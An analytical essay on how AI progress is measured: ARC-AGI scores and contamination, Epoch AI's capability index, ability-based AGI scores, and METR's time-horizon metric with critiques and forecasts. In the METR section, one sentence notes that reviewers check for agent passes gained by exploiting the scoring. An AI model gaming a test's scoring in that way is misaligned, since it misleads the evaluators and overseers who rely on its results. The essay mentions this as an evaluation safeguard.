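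ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes to solve one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released it in March 2025 and ran a competition for systems running on limited hardware. That year's winner scored 24%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, at $13.62 a puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues suspected that the large companies were using scale to cover up a lack of reasoning, because small systems did so badly.

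Later results have weakened that argument. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the next competition and that the winner scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The entry ran without internet access on four modest graphics chips. Its agents write programs to transform the grids, test them on the examples and revise the results.

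Some of the progress may still come from a subtle form of contamination. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that a developer can repeatedly have a model generate new puzzles and solve them, then train it on the solutions that a checker confirms. After millions of such puzzles, little in the secret test is new to the model, even though nobody has leaked a question. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 used ARC's own numbering for the colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. This shows that the model had been trained on a good deal of ARC data, but not how much its score depended on it.

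ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid, has a handful of possible actions, and gets no instructions, not even what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

**score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²**

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, credit for beating the human baseline is capped, and later levels count for more. At launch, the best model scored 0.5%.

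Part of that failure came from the test's software. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had traced failures to false beliefs the models formed about the games. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official software deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and discarded the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Both explanations can be true, since a model that keeps losing its earlier conclusions will probably misunderstand the game. The Decoder reported that Chollet considered such settings fair if they were available to all customers and the developer disclosed them along with the cost.

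The organisers now report two results, one with the standard software and one with an adapter that lets a model use its provider's memory features. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, its report on GPT-6 Astra, its launch paper and Faisal.

| Model | 2026 | Standard software | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | — |
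| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had also scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The organisers had paid their human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

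The action count also doesn't fully answer Chollet's original question, because it measures only the experience a player needs within the game, not what the player learned before. A person starts with one lifetime of experience, while a model has been trained on a large part of the internet and possibly on many similar games. Chollet's definition requires accounting for this earlier learning in both cases.

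### What "easy for humans" means

The organisers say that people can solve 100% of each version, which is true in a narrow sense. Ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. Every game is solvable, but one person may not be able to solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median among those who completed it, so it excludes people who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

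The human baselines for the earlier versions have similar discrepancies. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tested the hidden puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%, but Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which the average crowd worker solved 77% of a public set. On the second version, the average tester scored 60%. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think was 25 points above that average but 15 points below the human baseline of 100%. The higher baseline is reasonable for judging whether humans can solve a puzzle, but it doesn't describe a typical person well.

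### Whether the gap is real or made to order

The foundation says it wants to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level ability, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". When AI closes one gap, the designers look for another. Chollet explained why in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, so as long as designers can find such tasks, machines still lack something that people have.

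Past results give this view some support. For years, larger language models scored barely higher than smaller ones on the first version of the test, while their scores on exams like MMLU rose sharply. Models did much better on the puzzles only when they began to reason before answering, a change that turned out to matter for programming and much else. A random collection of AI's weak spots would have been unlikely to reveal that change so clearly.

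Critics can reply that a test made of tasks AI fails at will start near zero however capable AI has become. A designer could make a similar test for people. Chollet himself lists multiplying ten-digit numbers among the things human minds handle badly, and with enough such tasks the designer could publish a new edition every year in which people scored almost nothing. The test would reveal real human limits but would be a poor measure of how far people were from machine-level ability overall. The starting score of each ARC-AGI version has the same defect. A score of 0.5% proved that AI had a weakness, but not how much human work required the missing ability.

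How long each version lasts is more informative than the initial scores on it. On the first version, AI systems took five years to reach 85%, the target in the organisers' competitions. On the second, they came within half a point of that in eleven months, and on the third they reached 99.9% in less than six months, though only with the adapter. Designers seem to be finding it harder to make simple tasks that stay hard for AI. But part of the acceleration must come from money and attention, since few large companies were trying to solve the first version in 2020.

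A system can get a perfect score and still be unable to do many other tasks. The organisers do not consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% with the adapter but did acceptable work on only 41% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Tasks of that kind that ordinary people can do in a few minutes may be hard to find. If most human testers fail them too, a low AI score will no longer show that machines fall short of a typical person.

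## Putting general capability on a single scale

To estimate a growth rate over several years, forecasters need a scale that outlasts individual tests. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides one by adjusting for the difficulty of different benchmarks, much as an examination board does for different exam papers. The index gives a growth rate but has no value for human-level ability. Other researchers have instead listed the mental abilities of an adult and worked out how many of them a model has.

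### How the index joins tests together

Any one benchmark separates models only within a limited range of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked about 40 benchmarks, covering about 200 models, through the models tested on several of them. They assumed that a single number can describe how capable a model is, which they admit is an over-simplification.

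The mathematics comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore distinguishes similar models well, but models soon improve beyond the range it can measure.

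Turning the formula around gives the distance between a model and a test:

**C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α**

Suppose three models take an easy test and a hard one, both with a slope of 0.1, and model A's capability is set at 100.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 100 |
| B | 82% | 18% | 115 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 140 |

Model A scored 50% on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is also 100. Model B scored 82% on the easy test, which puts it 15 points above that test, at 115. It scored 18% on the hard test, which puts it 15 points below that one, so the hard test's difficulty is 130. Model C is 10 points above the hard test, at 140. A and C never took the same test, but B's scores on both tests make it possible to calculate that they are 40 points apart. An error in B's scores can therefore affect the estimates for other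 tests and models. If B had scored 27% on the hard test, the estimates for that test and for model C would both be five points lower.

In practice the slopes are also unknown and the scores are noisy, so Epoch estimates everything together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was fixed at the freezing and boiling points of water. The other models' scores are relative to those two.

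### The trend, and a change of method

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for the leading non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5, the last of these non-reasoning models, came out two months after o1 but scored about five points lower.

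Epoch's trend line, based on data from the start of September 2026, projected a leading score of 168 by 12 November, with a 90% chance that a new leading model at that date would score between 164.5 and 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, near the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but cautioned that the score was a single data point.

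Epoch had changed its method a few days earlier. The old version found one best-fitting set of values and estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data. The new version is Bayesian. It starts with a wide range of possible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and narrows each range according to how well the values explain the scores. This lets Epoch estimate the probability that one model is better than another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first place. Under the new method, Astra has a 72% chance of being the more capable model. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average, so the change probably explains little of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend.

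The new method has a weakness that will matter more as models improve. It cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula predicts 99% for a model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty and 99.9% for one 33 points above. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) pointed out that the choice of replacement value affects the index.

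### No mark for human level

The index gives a present value of 174 and a growth rate of 14 a year, but a forecast also needs the score at which AI would reach human level. If that score were 200, human-level AI would be a little under two years away, and if it were 250, more than five, but there is no evidence for either figure. Epoch AI explains that the scale has no maximum and that a score has meaning only in comparison with others. Today's highest scores can't be taken as the endpoint either, because the two models at the top of the index fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its own employees, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

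Adding people to the index as extra test-takers would not reliably locate human level, because the formula gives each benchmark the same difficulty for everyone. Most people find ARC-AGI's coloured grids fairly easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. For years, language models were good at the science questions and bad at the grids. No single ranking of the two tests by difficulty fits both groups, so a person's position on the index would depend heavily on which benchmarks the researchers included. A separate scale for each ability would solve this, but machines would then reach human level on different dates for different abilities, and someone would still have to decide which date counted.

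### A percentage of human ability

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by finding which abilities tend to go together in more than a century of test results. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, weighted each at 10%, and described tests for the narrower skills within each one. A system that passes all the tests scores 100%.

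| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
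| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep learning from recent experience. The tests check, for example, whether a system remembers the gist of a story, or keeps applying a user's corrections in later sessions without a reminder. Because the total is a simple sum, a system that failed all of these tests but got full marks everywhere else would score 90%. But an employee who forgot each day's work overnight couldn't do most jobs, however well they read, reasoned and calculated. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together instead of adding them, would give both models zero.

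Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they state that the score does not directly predict automation. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean that it could do 57% of people's work, or that developers had done 57% of the work needed to reach AGI. Speed counts as much as reasoning in the score, though their relative importance varies by job. A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, which matter a lot in some occupations and hardly at all in others.

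The score is also a poor basis for extrapolation. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so at the same pace the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, until early 2029. But storage, retrieval and speed did not improve, so extrapolating each of them separately gives no date. The missing points may require a new way for models to learn, so they could come all at once or take much longer than the earlier points did. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it identifies what is missing. However, it describes models as of August 2025, and the best models have since gained 24 points on Epoch's index.

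Another problem is that the tests are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which describes which abilities go together in people. A model trained on text may not share that structure. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult. The tests can still show what a machine lacks compared with a person, but passing a few tests in one area is weaker evidence of the rest of that ability in a machine than in a person.

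### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind has tried to avoid a single total score. In 2023 its researchers proposed Levels of AGI, a series of stages based on how capable and how general a system is. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) developed the approach by dividing cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

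One proposal is to give the same unpublished tests, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, the system would receive a percentile showing what share of the people it outperformed. These percentiles would not be averaged, so the results would show if a system was at the 99th percentile for reasoning but the 20th for learning. A score below the human median on even one faculty would suggest that the system would struggle with some real work.

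Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including Hendrycks's, for incomplete coverage and weak comparisons with people. Their own framework addresses the weak comparisons in principle, but the three profiles they present are hypothetical. They found few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition, so a real profile would have gaps where a system might be weakest.

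One of the framework's several possible endpoints is a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties. This is considerably more demanding than matching a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but still far below half. A system could therefore fall short of this standard in one or two faculties and still be as good an all-rounder as most people.

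The two frameworks could also give different results for memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers increasingly sell models and tools together. They acknowledge that this resembles calling someone more intelligent for having a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, not ways of compensating for its absence. A model that keeps good notes might pass a memory test under the first approach and fail under the second, although an employer might not care whether it remembered something or looked it up.

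### Whether every point is worth the same

Critics argue that none of these measures is an interval scale of AI capability, so differences and rates of change may have no definite meaning. A percentile only describes a position in a ranking. A ten-point rise in the AGI score represents a different improvement depending on whether it comes from memory or hearing. The criticism matters most for Epoch's index, because Epoch treats a 10-point gain as equally impressive, in theory, anywhere on the scale and uses changes in the slope to judge whether progress has accelerated.

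The spacing of the index depends on the S-shaped curve in its formula. With Epoch's curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark represents about as large a gain in capability as a rise from 95% to 98%. With a curve based on the normal distribution, which test designers also use, the second rise would represent only about two-thirds as large a gain as the first. Both curves rank models in much the same order, and swapping one for the other would probably not change the overall picture much. A more drastic change to the spacing could. If each point above 137 counted as only 0.43 of a point, every model would keep its rank, but the rate since September 2024 would fall from 14 points a year to 6, and the acceleration would disappear.

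Epoch's defenders can reasonably answer that example by pointing to the formula's assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, once it has been shifted and stretched. If they do, squeezing the scale above 137 would put a kink in the curve of every benchmark that spans that point, so there would be some evidence for the unsqueezed scale. But real benchmark curves fit the shape only approximately, most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, and few benchmarks cover both the weakest and the strongest models. The data therefore support some spacings better than others but don't determine a single one.

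A more worrying possibility is that the benchmarks changed along with the models. Designers make tests to distinguish between current systems, and from 2024 they released many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began training models to reason. On average, the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. If "general capability" came to mean the things reasoning models do best, those models' scores would rise faster even if their other abilities improved at the old pace.

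Epoch found a similar change of pace in some other measures, but many of those also rely on reasoning or programming tasks and may share the distortion. WeirdML, whose slope is shallow, showed no acceleration. The comparison between o1 and GPT-4.5 is better evidence that capability jumped when reasoning models arrived, because the two came out within about ten weeks of each other and we only have to rank them to say that o1 was ahead. It is less certain that progress has been faster ever since, because that depends on comparing the size of points at 140 with the size of points at 160.

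The dispute matters for one of the main proposed uses of the index. Ho and colleagues suggest monitoring it for signs that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and in simulations they could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. But the simulated data came from a known scale. In real data, a change in the mix of benchmarks could also look like an acceleration, so someone would have to check whether the faster pace also appeared on a fixed set of older tests that models had not yet saturated.

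Some findings don't require the scale to have equal steps. For example, the training compute needed to reach a given score can be compared across years because each comparison is between models at the same level. Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls about sixfold a year, which is faster than the yearly tripling of efficiency used in Crox's revision of Cotra's forecast. However, they got this figure by attributing part of the rise in capability to extra computation and the rest to better software, so it does depend on the scale's spacing. Comparing the training compute of models with equal scores would be a cleaner test.

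Even if every point on the index marked an equal step, the index would measure only how well models answer benchmark questions. A student who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not 50% better in any useful sense. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon. As with the two descriptions of progress in chess, neither is the true shape. The time horizon does have a true zero and a familiar unit, and forecasters can at least argue about what a machine that finishes a month-long task could do.

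## The length of tasks AI can finish

The time horizon measures an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person needs for them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They chose human time as a unit that would connect one benchmark to the next. In a blog post with the same title, METR expected human time to track difficulty for AI agents (language models with tools that let them act step by step) because agents usually have the knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

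### Timing the people

The first version of the test had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single-step tasks that took under a minute, and seven were the eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench. The rest ranged from a minute to about 30 hours.

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
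| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed their attempts at the tasks, which totaled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer finishes in an hour, another takes four hours and a third gives up, METR ignores the third attempt and counts the task as two hours long, the square root of one times four. If nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, METR uses an expert's estimate.

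On the tasks longer than a minute, the people METR hired succeeded in 286 of 558 timed attempts, so an AI agent that completes half of its tasks does roughly as well as they did.

METR then gives the same instructions to an AI agent, which attempts each task six to eight times. Software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and human reviewers look for passes the agent got by exploiting the scoring.

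### From passes and fails to a number of hours

The results are a scatter of success rates, high for short tasks and low for long ones. To reduce them to one number, METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses in its index, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The curve can be written in terms of odds:

**odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β**

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. Researchers choose the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Similar tasks count for less than unrelated ones, so nine variations on a crossword puzzle together count as three tasks.

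Two agents with the same 50% horizon of two hours can have different chances of finishing a shorter task. On a 30-minute task, h ÷ t is 4, so an agent with β = 1 has 4 to 1 odds of success, or an 80% chance, while an agent with β = 0.5 has 2 to 1 odds, or a 67% chance.

| Human time | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
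| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, given by h ÷ 4^(1/β). It is 30 minutes for the first agent and 7.5 minutes for the second. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were about a fifth of their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β slightly below 1.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work on its own for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Giving an agent more of the same work does not lengthen the horizon. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

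A model tends to pass or fail a given task consistently, even when the task's length is close to the model's horizon. METR tested this on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours with GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. Repeated attempts by one model at one task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore unpredictable on a new two-hour task, but fairly predictable once someone has tried it on that task.

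The horizon applies only to work like the tasks in the test, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the human times reflect how long newcomers take. When METR gave some of its own code repairs to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR therefore advises readers to interpret a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

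### Seven months, then about four

In 2019, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon of the 13 models in the March 2025 paper, at about 50 minutes. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had few models to judge by.

In early 2026 METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228, and it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR tested 14 models again and compared the trends:

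| Period | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (old figures for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two versions covered mostly the same models, so the choice of models cannot explain much of the difference in growth rate. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the growth rate depends partly on which tasks the testers wrote. The horizon grows 4.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 165 days, and 6.9-fold if it doubles every 131 days.

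### Running out of long tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is close to the horizon of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, and the high end is longer than a 40-hour work week.

The interval was so wide because few tasks were hard enough to show where the model began to fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. Finding where a curve crosses 50% requires many failures on tasks beyond that point, but there were only a handful. The lengths of the longest tasks were also the least certain, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its longest group and estimated the other 26. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude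 Mythos, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which meant the suite had saturated about 14 months after METR introduced it.

The chart gained no new models until 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also added more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement, and models still did worse than people on this open-ended work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that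 take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

That fits the earlier figures fairly well. Starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. But timing people gets harder with every doubling. METR has typically collected about four attempts per task. Four attempts at each of four month-long tasks would take more hours than all the human testing behind the 2025 paper, even if nobody gave up and had to be replaced. The human times for longer tasks will probably depend even more on estimates.

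### How much the estimates depend on the analysis

Alexander Barry examined the calculation in a March 2026 note for METR, shortly after the organisation found a mistake in it. An unneeded term in the fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too flat and raised the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. Barry tried many other reasonable analyses, most of which lowered recent models' 50% horizons and often raised their 80% horizons.

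In one experiment, he changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. The logistic curve implies near-certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fit flattens the curve to make those failures less improbable. The flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so careless errors on trivial tasks had raised the original estimate.

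A few tasks could affect the estimated horizon as much as the shape of the curve does. When Barry left out the tasks METR had published, which a developer might have trained on, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects the model is simply very good at that kind of optimisation problem.

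Barry was least sure how much errors in the human times affect the results. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks listed as longest include a disproportionate number of overestimates, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. One rough correction cuts the best models' time horizons by 30%, but he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. He still considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's published intervals already include that uncertainty, and most of his alternative estimates fell inside them.

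Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The spline also predicted results on unseen tasks better, especially for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o.

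Although time has a true zero, an AI system that goes from five hours to ten has not necessarily improved by the same amount as one that goes from five minutes to ten. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially so far, but they point out that nobody has reason to assume the relationship stays straight for tasks longer than the 30 hours METR had then tested. Beyond that length, it could turn flat again or become much steeper. If it turned flat, a small improvement in AI would make the horizon jump suddenly.

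They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at these tasks, with the hours on its axis only roughly right.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compared it with a formula in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. The two methods gave nearly the same ranking of models and similar time horizons. On this account, METR's logistic curve is a convenient summary of results but doesn't explain why models fail on longer tasks.

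The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28 to 47%, since people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people raised or lowered horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

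If METR's professionals all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error that the public data cannot rule out: METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler's analysis also kept METR's tasks as they were. When METR replaced some of them for version 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, a larger change than any in that analysis.

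### Forecasts made from the trend

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. That forecast already looks too late. Their seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of about five and a half hours in September 2026, but the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, around seven times as long. One working month is only two more doublings away, so for it to arrive even in late 2028, the early end of their range, the doubling time would have to lengthen to more than a year.

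The best-known forecast on the other side comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It included a superexponential curve, in which each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, an infinite number of doublings fit into 40 months, so such a curve reaches any task length by a fixed date.

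The *AI 2027* curve projected an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August, and a commenter there correctly doubted that any model would close the gap by the end of the year. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about a quarter of what the curve had projected for two months earlier. The curve has stayed too high since. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that it was more than a hundred times higher than the horizons OpenAI and Google had measured on their own internal work. It was also about three times higher than the METR-style horizons that Naam's figures imply for the same models, so the scenario was too optimistic even about benchmark tasks.

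In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled having thought it plausible that larger training runs would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not dramatically so. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, returning to an earlier pace once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. In November the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

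Cotra's forecasts are the easiest to score because she gave a range. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours to allow for recent acceleration, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later. By 5 March she had called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents' horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

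The week-long horizon reported in November is close to the top of her January range and well below her March guess. If it doubles once more by the end of December, it will reach about 80 hours, which is between those two forecasts. She was right that her first forecast was too low, but she seems to have overcorrected in response to a single model's result, which had a very wide interval. The comparison is rough because the November test includes more open-ended tasks than the one she had in mind.

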